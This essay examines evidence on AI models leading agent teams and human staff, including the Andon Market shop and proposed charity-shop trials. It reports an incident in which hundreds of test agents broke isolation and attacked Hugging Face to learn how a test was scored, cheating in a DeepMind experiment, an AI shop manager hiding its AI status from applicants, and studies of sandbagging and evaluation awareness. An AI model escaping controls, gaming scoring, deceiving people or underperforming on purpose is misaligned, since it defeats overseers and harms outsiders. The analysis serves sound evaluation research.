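A test with human followers can take weeks, but a team of AI agents can finish an exercise in minutes. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, an experiment on managers in AI teams, produced 86 business reports in about six hours for an estimated $48. Such tests can show how well a model leads agents, but whether the results also apply to people depends on which of the five functions the test measures.

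### When a leader helps a team of agents

Some teams have no use for a leader. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, studied teams of three agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents first answered each question independently, and a majority vote on those answers served as the baseline. The team then either discussed the question without direction or followed one of three rules based on theories of human leadership:

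- A *transactional* leader accepts answers that meet a standard and sends back the rest.
- A *transformational* leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- A *situational* leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and otherwise brings it to a close.

Kwak tested the three rules with three models on four sets of questions and compared each result with the vote. Only two of the 36 comparisons showed a clear gain, both with Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. The situational rule raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the transformational rule by 5.7. Only the situational rule also beat undirected discussion, by 8 points.

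The gain over the vote depends on how often a leader repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones:

gain = P(wrong) × recovery − P(right) × breakage.

P(wrong) and P(right) are the chances that the first vote is wrong or right. Recovery is the share of wrong votes that end up corrected, and breakage is the share of right votes that end up wrong. For Llama 4 Scout on social norms, the situational rule's gain was about 0.57 × 0.285 − 0.43 × 0.18, or 8.5 percentage points, which matches the measured gain apart from rounding. Across all the models and question sets, the rule corrected 14% of wrong votes and made 4.1% of right ones wrong. At those rates, the rule helps only if the first vote is wrong more than about 23% of the time.

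Kwak proposes that a leader helps when the team's first vote is often wrong, the team can find a better answer, and it would not find that answer through undirected discussion. Difficult mathematics problems failed the third condition. Llama 4 Scout's teams corrected 41% of their wrong votes through undirected discussion, but only 28% under the situational rule. Contested moral questions failed the second condition, because the "right" answer was the majority opinion of a divided online crowd. Only one combination of model and questions met all three conditions, so Kwak treats them as a hypothesis.

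This matters for inability arguments because a model that adds nothing to such a team may still be a good leader. Before counting the result as a failure, an evaluator should show that another leader improves the same team's results on the same task.

The leaders in these comparisons were fixed rules, so the comparisons show little about how well a model leads when it makes its own choices. Kwak also let a model coordinate the team with free-form messages. This coordinator lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 points on all four question sets when the teams ran on Google's Gemma 4. In the one case where the situational rule had clearly helped, the coordinator did 6 points worse than the rule. These results are poor, but the models were much weaker than the best of 2026, and all the agents saw the same information, so the coordinator had no private clues to collect.

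### When a manager asks for revisions

*Loop-Back Authority* examines a power that managers usually have, which is to send work back. For each of 43 laptops, two teams of agents each wrote a business report from the product's specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. The manager of the hierarchical team could send work back at most twice, while the manager of the flat team could only comment and pass the work on.

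A panel of five AI models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful (4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62) and slightly clearer. The hierarchical teams processed 51.5% more text. The difference in ratings seems to come from the revisions, because the hierarchical teams' first drafts closely resembled the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". The second drafts had more hedges but otherwise changed little, and the typical revision kept 88% of the previous text. The writers apparently responded to criticism by softening their claims instead of reconsidering them.

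The paper concludes that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work. This is plausible, since earlier studies that favoured hierarchy used questions with easily checked answers, but the experiment did not test it. Only the list of specifications in each report could be checked against a known answer, and every specification was correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so the managers had almost nothing to correct there. Human readers also may not notice the loss of quality. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce.

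A model managing other AI agents may look bad at checking work because those agents respond to criticism by hedging. A human writer told that a paragraph is weak might instead rewrite it or argue back. Evaluators should compare drafts from before and after each instruction, and try the same manager with followers built on other models.

### Followers that cooperate and followers that don't

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) measured how much models differ as team members. In the study, 41 open-weight models played six games from behavioral economics. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, in 17,388 simulations.

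In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own part of a joint product. The product fails if any part is too poor, but drawing heavily leaves less for everyone. Models that drew more from the pool later produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. After accounting for model size and benchmark scores, a model that drew one standard deviation more than average scored about 0.23 lower for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

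Other games gave mixed results. In one, where the payoff depends on whoever makes the least effort, models that tried harder wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete. Kumar and colleagues describe all these links as predictive rather than causal, because their controls may have missed a difference in ability that affects both the games and the reports.

None of these teams had a leader under test, but the results suggest that a leader's score will depend on which model plays the followers. One round of all six games takes about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for a single team project. An evaluator could use the games to pick followers that range from cooperative to selfish, then see whether a leader gets good work from all of them.

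### The AI Village's "Follow your leader!"

The AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest. Its agents have their own virtual computers and memory files, and they share a goal and a group chat, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In late May 2026, the organizers asked some of the agents to train a leader for themselves. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the first working version ran on a small model and could do little except send a chat message. The organizers then told the agents to start from Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model.

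AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) covers June 1 to 5, when the new leader took charge of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The organizers told them to follow the leader's instructions but let them replace it by a unanimous vote. The leader soon decided that the team would build a dashboard of the village's activity, and it assigned each agent a part. A first version was working within 40 minutes. The team merged about 50 sets of code changes that week, and the leader ran seven rounds of checks on the last day. According to the leader's own notes in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* (2026), nobody called a vote to replace it.

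The leader had more trouble keeping its followers working. Claude Opus 4.8 kept pausing after the leader had forbidden it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often searched the chat history for new instructions instead of finding something useful to do. Automatic reminders prompted both to keep working, so software did some of the leader's job.

When the leader ran out of credits on Friday afternoon, the others kept reviewing and testing the code. Its absence may not have hurt the team much, but nobody measured this, and no similar team built the dashboard without a leader. The account of the week is also a summary by another AI model, with a warning that it may contain errors. A future version could measure the leader's effect by suspending the leader at random times and comparing the team's progress with and without it.

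### Roles and leaders in the Hugging Face incident

A month later, agents organized themselves on a far larger scale without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

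Some agents emerged as leaders. One took over the notes of another agent working on the same task and began to assign work. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Many of the agents that received its assignments passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Other agents became the main coordinators once the attack began.

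The agents also developed roles and rules. Some recruited volunteers for risky experiments, some were "owners" of shared resources, and agents could veto one another's plans. These rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

Leadership explains only part of why so many agents joined. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found that 25 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labor, and 97 at least partly because they were interested in the scoring. Most already had a motive of their own, which made them unusually easy to recruit.

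It is also unclear how much the leaders contributed. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had not found a general way to cheat the test by July 13. Early on July 12, the main coordinators stopped running, and activity then fell. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop does not show that the group depended on its leaders.

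Nevertheless, after this incident a developer could not plausibly argue that these models are unable to divide work among agents like themselves, since the models did so without instructions or scaffolding designed for it.

### From agents to people

Agents built on the same or similar models have an advantage over human groups in understanding each other. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents had similar training and tasks. People may therefore struggle with an AI leader's very short messages as well as its long, dense ones. Similar training can also give followers the same blind spots, in which case asking all of them adds less than asking people with different backgrounds.

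Agents also keep working in conditions that would make people leave. During the week of "Follow your leader!", Claude Opus 4.5 was in another chat room with no assigned leader and reportedly wrote hundreds of thousands of short philosophical texts.

Leading people may differ most from leading AI agents when the plan is illegal, because a human follower may lose their nerve or go to the police. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts from July for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. But this may not hold for other models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. Cheating spread quickly, and some agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it.

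| Function | Do results with agents carry over to people? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | Mostly | A plan for people has to allow for absences, delays and second thoughts |
| Assigning roles | In part | Copies of one model have the same skills, while people differ in skills and preferences |
| Pooling information | In part | Agents answer at once and rarely have a reason to hide what they know |
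| Checking work | In part | Finding a mistake is similar, but getting a follower to correct it may not be |
| Keeping people committed | Hardly | Agents need no pay, do not tire and seldom have anywhere else to go |

The best evidence for any of these judgments is the correlation between how well people lead agents and how well they lead other people. That correlation comes from short puzzles, so it mainly supports the entry on pooling information.

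Agents are sometimes harder to lead than people. They may stop when their instructions run out, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did, or respond to criticism by padding their work. This is a further reason not to treat a model's failure to lead agents as proof that it would fail to lead people. A success with agents is more informative for a safety case because it rules out a general claim that the model cannot organize a group, though it doesn't show whether people would stay.

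### If agents replace the staff

A critic could object that leading people will soon matter little, because anyone with a harmful project could use agents instead. In the earlier invented example, a model that had to recruit a specialist and keep the group together had a 0.12 chance of success. If an agent could do the technical step as well as the specialist and needed no recruiting or encouragement, the chance would rise to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This concern is more than hypothetical, since hundreds of agents joined an attack without pay in July.

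A team of agents may not need a leader at all. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid in auctions to work on each stage of a task. They earn virtual money when their work helps, and a division of labor emerges from the bidding. If a project can run this way, a model's inability to lead would not make the project much less likely to succeed.

The objection is strongest for projects that take place entirely on computers. Other projects still need people to do physical work or to use access that only an employee has. Agents also need computing power, and a provider can stop them by cutting it off, which isn't possible with a group of people. A developer should therefore state, for each harmful strategy, whether the followers would be agents, people or both. If they would be agents, a test with agents has the advantage of measuring the danger directly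 at low cost, but the developer still needs evidence from human groups for any strategy that depends on people.

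## What happened when AI systems managed people

Few AI systems have been in charge of people for longer than a laboratory session. The longest public trial is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent named Luna. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened it on April 1, 2026. The company gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and instructed it to open a store and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna works through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers pick up a corded telephone and tell Luna what they are buying.

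Andon Labs has changed the model behind Luna several times. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but an Andon Labs post reproduced in the Indian newspaper Sakshi's article *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* says that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it dismissed a worker. In July it was running Claude Fable 5. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. The shop's record therefore covers at least three models, so it is limited evidence about any one of them.

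### Running the business

Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Some of its decisions were odd. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. It picked a painter who lived in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. The German trade site etailment reports that Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

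After five months the account held $61,186, according to Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian news report. etailment puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and the fees for the AI model at about the same. The shop's real loss was probably much larger than the fall in its balance, because the account seems not to have paid for everything. If the revenue went into it, about $59,000 came out. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month and the AI fees would take up about $57,500 of that, leaving little more than $1,000 for wages, stock and the mural.

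The screen in KQED's photograph also shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that was the balance, the account had lost about another $35,000 since the summer, but it could also be the shop's total sales.

The losses are weak evidence of poor planning. Many new shops lose money at first, nobody gave a human manager the same budget on the same street for comparison, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. The odd orders are more informative because a person would rarely make such mistakes, though someone who did could still run a shop.

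An earlier experiment suggests that better tools can prevent some of these losses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost. In the second phase, Claudius had a newer model and software for tracking customers, stock and payments, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The model and tools changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. That weakness would matter in a leader because a follower impersonating the boss could redirect the whole group.

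### Hiring people and giving them work

Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after a single one. Luna turned down students of computer science and physics because they had no retail experience. It had hired three people by the time of the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, which was reported from a visit to the shop.

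The job advertisements did not mention that the manager, Luna, was an AI system. Luna said that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent named Mona in charge. According to Fortune (2026), when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help. Together with Luna's hiring, this is good evidence that current models can recruit people for ordinary paid work, so a developer can no longer claim that they can't. But both agents had an advantage in recruiting. Andon Labs formally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so applicants who trusted the company only had to tolerate the agent. Recruiting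 people for a dangerous or illegal project would be much harder.

Luna was worse at organizing the people it had hired. It failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day and then emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Moneywise reports that Luna once arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not due to work. Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of the man it had hired, according to the business magazine SUCCESS.

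John Torous and Jill Noorily, two specialists in digital psychiatry, ran into a different problem when they tried to buy mugs from the shop in June. Luna was offline, and the employee there could not take their money because nobody had authorized it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A human manager who was sometimes unreachable would probably have told the staff how to take cash. Luna had apparently not decided who would take over when it was away, which is part of assigning roles.

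### Learning what the staff know

Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI system, Mona, stocked a café's kitchen in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and gave up the idea only after they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame" on a shelf visible to customers.

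A hidden profile task imitates this situation. The baristas knew what their kitchen could do, and Mona needed to ask them only one question before the order. They corrected Mona without being asked, so the café lost only some eggs and nobody got hurt. In a field trial, good followers can make up for a leader who doesn't ask, and an evaluator who looks only at the café's results would credit the leader with the followers' common sense.

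Luna did collect some information by itself. After security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, Luna added to the employee handbook. But camera footage only shows what people do. It would not have shown Luna what was happening with the worker it later dismissed, because some of the relevant conversations took place in person between that worker and Andon Labs' staff.

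### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days earned a written warning, and repeated violations after that could lead to dismissal (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*). Luna then lost track of the policy, and according to etailment, none of the 27 late arrivals led to a warning.

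One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The employee was on time for only six, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within a month, the policy required a warning at that point, unless Luna had excused one of the late arrivals. Luna may well have done so, because it habitually told people not to worry. Since the policy counted only unexcused lateness, it would have had little effect if Luna excused everyone.

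Andon Labs described what followed in a post of August 14, 2026, titled *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. Profile.ru, which had details of the shop's logs, gives the fullest sequence:

1. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that Luna find and study the forgotten handbook.
2. Luna noticed the repeated lateness and recommended a formal warning.
3. The staff member replied that the worker had already had several formal conversations in person, and asked Luna to consider whether the job was really right for them.
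4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, conceded that the staff member's request in the third step was a leading question. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss fired a human employee, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but it also called the firing "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

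Once Luna had the policy and the attendance record in front of it, it recommended a warning, as the policy prescribed. It could apply the rule, but for months it had not noticed that the rule applied. Its later recommendation to dismiss the worker shows less about its judgment, because by then a person had supplied new facts and hinted at the answer.

The published accounts disagree about whether the worker was warned before this. Goryachev writes that Luna gave no warning about any of the late shifts, while The Next Web reports that Luna gave months of progressive warnings and extra training. The in-person conversations may explain the difference. If Andon Labs' staff gave the warnings in those conversations, people had taken over part of the manager's job before anyone mentioned the handbook.

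Luna was also lenient in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, stopped answering messages and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". A single incident cannot show that the newer model was equally lenient in general, but it suggests that losing the handbook was not the only cause of Luna's leniency.

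Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models and reported that "most models would have done the same". This makes it less likely that the decision was a quirk of Opus 4.8. However, a replay that starts from the point of decision leaves out the months in which Luna failed to act. A better replay would start on the worker's first day, give each model the messages and shift records in order, and note when it first raised the lateness unprompted. Having human managers read the same records day by day would be an inexpensive way to test Petersson's belief that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. The replay could not show how the worker would have responded to an early warning, because the records would stay the same whatever the manager did.

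### Keeping the staff at work

The shop kept at least some of its staff. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires in August had worked there part-time since it opened. Employees seem to have appreciated that Luna wrote friendly messages and gave time off freely. But another worker, Felix Carson, told a reporter that he found the arrangement distasteful and was there because he needed a job. Andon Labs guaranteed the wages, so people had a good reason to stay whoever managed them.

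Luna had less success getting people to do things they did not want to do. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the worker Luna later dismissed asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

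The AI then replaced the worker too quickly. Andon Labs says it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. A manager who had just lost an employee over chronic lateness might have treated the missed interview as a bad sign.

So the trial provides little evidence about whether Luna could keep a group committed without paying its members. Luna's leniency could also come from either a lack of skill or a trained tendency to be agreeable, and a developer would have to distinguish between them before citing the case as evidence of inability.

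### How much people helped

In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It listed orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, it reported the problem to "the Board", its name for the people who oversee it. The Next Web, however, says every consequential decision followed a human prompt. Neither claim fits the whole record. Nobody seems to have told Luna whom to hire in the spring, which was a consequential decision. But people did much of the work of managing the one employee who caused trouble.

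| Matter | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Fitted out and stocked the shop | Signed a three-year lease |
| Employment | Chose the workers | Employed them and guaranteed their pay |
| Employment law | Did not follow it reliably | Stepped in several times |
| Broken checkout tool | Reported the fault | Received the report, since Luna could not repair it |
| Lateness | Excused it | Spoke to the worker in person |
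| Attendance policy | Wrote it, then lost track of it | Told the agent to look for it |
| Dismissal | Recommended a warning, then dismissal | Asked a leading question, reviewed the decision and carried it out |
| Café supplies | Ordered eggs that nobody could cook | Explained why the oven would not work |

The table includes only the interventions that someone chose to publish. Leah Stamm, Luna's regular contact at Andon Labs, may have given it a lot of routine help. Software also alerts the company when Luna breaks its standing instructions, and staff can then write to it on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier version of this oversight for the AI agents running its vending machines. Staff could follow almost every conversation with customers, but not all of the agents' reasoning and use of tools, so the company added other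 AI agents to watch for misconduct such as scamming customers.

Monitoring of this kind detects actions an agent should not have taken, so it can easily miss a failure to act, such as the Andon Market agent's failure to enforce the lateness policy. Goryachev suggests a report listing every policy that was not enforced over a given period, which would have revealed the lateness early. Such a report would also have counted as help to the agent, so an evaluator testing whether a model can manage people would have to record it.

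### Events organized by AI agents

Attendance is a simple measure of recruiting because guests are unpaid and can stay home. In 2025, four agents in the AI Village set out to bring 100 guests to an event and drew about 25. They also hallucinated a mailing list. That error could be worse than a badly written invitation, because agents that treat their invitations as already sent have no reason to look for other guests.

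Twenty-five guests is a quarter of the goal, but the organizers chose that goal, and four people with no budget and no reputation might not have done better. In June 2026, newer models in the village organized an event with a human helper. We can't tell from the two events how much the models had improved, because a helper can fix problems such as a wrong address or a missing permit, so any increase in attendance could be due as much to the helper as to the models. To compare generations of models, AI Digest would have to give both the same goal and the same helper under the same rules. It would also have to repeat the event several times, because weather and the choice of day can easily change attendance at a single event more than a better organizer would.

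### Studies with a human manager for comparison

Controlled studies include the comparison that these trials lack, but their tasks are narrower. *AI and jobs*, the 2025 review that reported on Mechanical Turk workers, concluded that people dislike being managed by an AI system, though it found no measured difference in their performance.

A study that finds no measured difference between AI and human managers may still be unable to rule out a large one. In the workplace trial that the BBC reported, for example, the figures were 44% for the AI manager and 45% for the human one. If 100 employees had worked under each manager and each figure was the share who planned their day, the 95% interval for the difference would run from the AI manager doing 15 percentage points worse to it doing 13 points better. Such a result would not let a developer show that the model manages badly, or let a company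 selling AI managers show that they are as good as people.

The workers' dislike could also affect performance later. Someone who dislikes their manager may do an hour's work as well as anyone and then decline to come back. A one-session study would miss that refusal. Andon Market ran for months and could have shown whether people leave, but with three employees and guaranteed wages, a resignation would have been hard to interpret.

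### A field trial that would fix the comparison

Luna hired people, which shows that a model with Luna's tools, budget and backing can do so. But a single shop cannot show what the manager contributed, because nobody knows how the same shop would have done under a person or with no manager. To find out, researchers would need to run more shops and vary only the manager.

A chain of small charity shops would suit this well, since the shops already have premises, stock and staff. Each shop would spend eight weeks with an AI manager, eight with a human manager and eight with no manager, only a written handbook for staff to follow. The researchers would randomly assign each shop one of the six possible orders of these conditions. Both kinds of manager would work remotely through the same phone line, chat program and cameras, so that the human manager would not have the advantage of being in the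 shop. Staff habits outlast a change of manager, so the researchers would exclude the first two weeks of each period from the results.

The main measure could be the share of planned opening hours that a shop is actually open. This depends on scheduling, punctuality and finding replacements, and staff cannot easily inflate it. The researchers would also record sales, costly ordering mistakes, and how many people quit.

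Comparing each shop with itself greatly reduces the number of shops needed. For two conditions, the number is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *s*² / *d*².

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation, across shops, of the difference between the two conditions. As in the laboratory trial, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d* is 5 percentage points of opening time and *s* is 8 points. Then *n* is 6.18 × 64 / 25, or about 16 shops. Using 18 shops would allow for the small sample and let three shops follow each order. If the researchers instead gave each shop a single manager throughout, and opening time varied between shops with a standard deviation of 15 points, they would need about 112 shops for each condition.

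As in the laboratory, arguing that the AI system can't manage people requires comparing it with having no manager. If the AI system adds nothing, a trial in the same 18 shops would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 5 points.

Even 18 shops might not produce another worker who is late for most shifts, so the researchers could stage rare problems. In each period, one employee would agree to arrive late on three days the researchers choose, and the researchers would count the days until the manager says anything. They could also send a delivery to the wrong shop, or tell one employee about a road closure and see whether the manager learns of it in time. All the employees should know beforehand that the trial includes staged events and that some of their managers may be AI systems.

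The rules for human help should be the same in every condition. One contact person would answer the managers' questions by text, ideally without knowing which manager is human, and would log each message as an answer to a question, an unrequested reminder, or a suggested decision. The researchers would report the results twice, once as they happened and once with every unrequested reminder or suggestion counted as a failure. For Andon Market, the first report would show a dismissal that followed the policy, while the second would show that the manager missed the problem.

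Researchers could test the effect of reminders separately. In a randomly chosen half of the weeks, every manager would receive the same neutral instruction to compare the attendance record with the handbook. If the AI manager enforced the policy only in those weeks, its weakness would be easy to repair, so a developer could not rely on that weakness in a safety case. The researchers should give the AI system strong scaffolding and keep the model fixed for the whole trial.

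Guaranteed pay and legal protection should stay, even though they make the manager's job easier. An independent personnel officer would decide on all dismissals. The researchers can measure a manager's firmness by when it recommends a warning or dismissal, so nobody has to lose a job for the data. To test whether employees stay for reasons other than pay, they could offer some of them a transfer to another shop in the chain at the same wage and count how many accept under each manager.

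The AI system would not be the largest expense. Its fees at Andon Market were about $4,000 a month, so using it for eight weeks in each of 18 shops would cost roughly $130,000. Renting 18 shops for the 24 weeks at Andon Market's rate would cost about $750,000, which is the main reason to use existing shops.

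## Judging whether a poor result shows inability

Suppose the charity shops do no better under the AI manager than with the written handbook. The model may be unable to manage a shop, but it may also have lost a file, excused people out of habit, run out of computing budget or done badly on purpose. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could fix most of these problems, so a developer has to rule them out before citing the result as evidence of inability.

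After checking that human leaders could succeed with the same followers, tools and time, the reviewer should read the log of what the model saw, wrote and did. The log can show when the group's work began to go wrong and what the model knew at that point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analyses transcripts in this way in its tests of AI agents.

### Memory, tools and computing power

A leader that lacks a fact has a different problem from one that misjudges it. The Next Web reported that Luna had forgotten its attendance policy. A weekly automatic reminder might have fixed the problem.

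Anthropic came to a similar view of Claudius, the agent that ran its lunchroom shop. In the first phase, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Anthropic thought many of Claudius's mistakes very likely came from missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. For the second phase, Anthropic added such tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Anthropic concluded the tools and fixed procedures helped the shop's finances more than the chief executive's leadership did. This may not show that the AI led poorly, because good fixed procedures may have left the chief executive little to add.

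Better software does not always improve a model's results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial programs with METR's own scaffolds on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with a simple loop that takes one action at a time. GPT-5 did slightly worse with Codex than with METR's scaffold, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason the commercial programs didn't help may be that people mostly use them interactively and check in on the work.

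In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model tends not to reopen items it has already ticked off a list. If so, it might do better in a scaffold without a to-do list. Evaluators should try several kinds of scaffolding, including one that splits the leader's job among copies of the model. AISI's list of elicitation methods includes setups in which copies criticize one another's work.

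A model that fails because its computing budget is too small can also appear to lack ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. The number of tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Mistaking a small budget for inability is therefore more likely in an eight-week leadership test than in a one-hour puzzle.

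More computing power may help an AI system less with leading people than with hacking. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little gain on a set of health questions. A leader may not find out for weeks that a decision has offended someone. The reviewer should ask for scores at several amounts of computing power. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, the test has not reached the model's limit.

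### Trained habits

A model may know what a strict manager would do and still not do it. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's second report, also called *Project Vend*, attributes many of Claudius's problems to its training to be helpful, which led it to put being nice ahead of making money. Anthropic mentioned training the model by rewarding good business decisions as one remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Luna's leniency may also come from training to be helpful.

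To find out, an evaluator can first tell the model to enforce the rules strictly. If adding that one sentence to its instructions fixes the problem, the earlier result shows almost nothing about the model's ability. Otherwise, the evaluator can train the model on examples of firm and fair managers and repeat the test.

A developer may reply that users cannot retrain a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. This can be a good defence, but it is a control argument under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, because it relies on a restriction.

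A lack of improvement after training also doesn't prove inability. Clymer and colleagues note that the training examples may be too few or too similar, that the training process can fail, and that a sufficiently advanced system might resist it. They consider reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, less reliable for this purpose because it mainly strengthens behaviour the model already shows. It is also slow for leadership, since an eight-week project yields only one final result. Evaluators could train the model on thousands of short projects with AI followers and save the human groups for the final test.

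### Recognizing a test and holding back

Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model hides what it can do, usually by deliberately doing badly on a test. To do this only on tests, a model has to recognize them, and current models often can. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

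Most of the test records were short chats, so the study shows little about long projects with real people. A model leading volunteers in useful work would probably have fewer clues that it was being tested than one leading simulated followers.

A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1 percent, meaning a difference in how often they complied with requests depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It also cites a study which found that models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested.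 None of this research measured whether models lead badly on purpose.

Sandbagging is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which held back on tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. But training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back on that task. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been holding back. The method is still good enough to support an argument that a model lacks an ability, because the developer needs to know what the model can do at its best.

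These tasks, however, had clear right answers. Training on different tasks did not restore performance, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a perfect demonstration may be impossible to produce for open-ended work. Evaluators could record a good leader for eight weeks, but another group would have needed different decisions.

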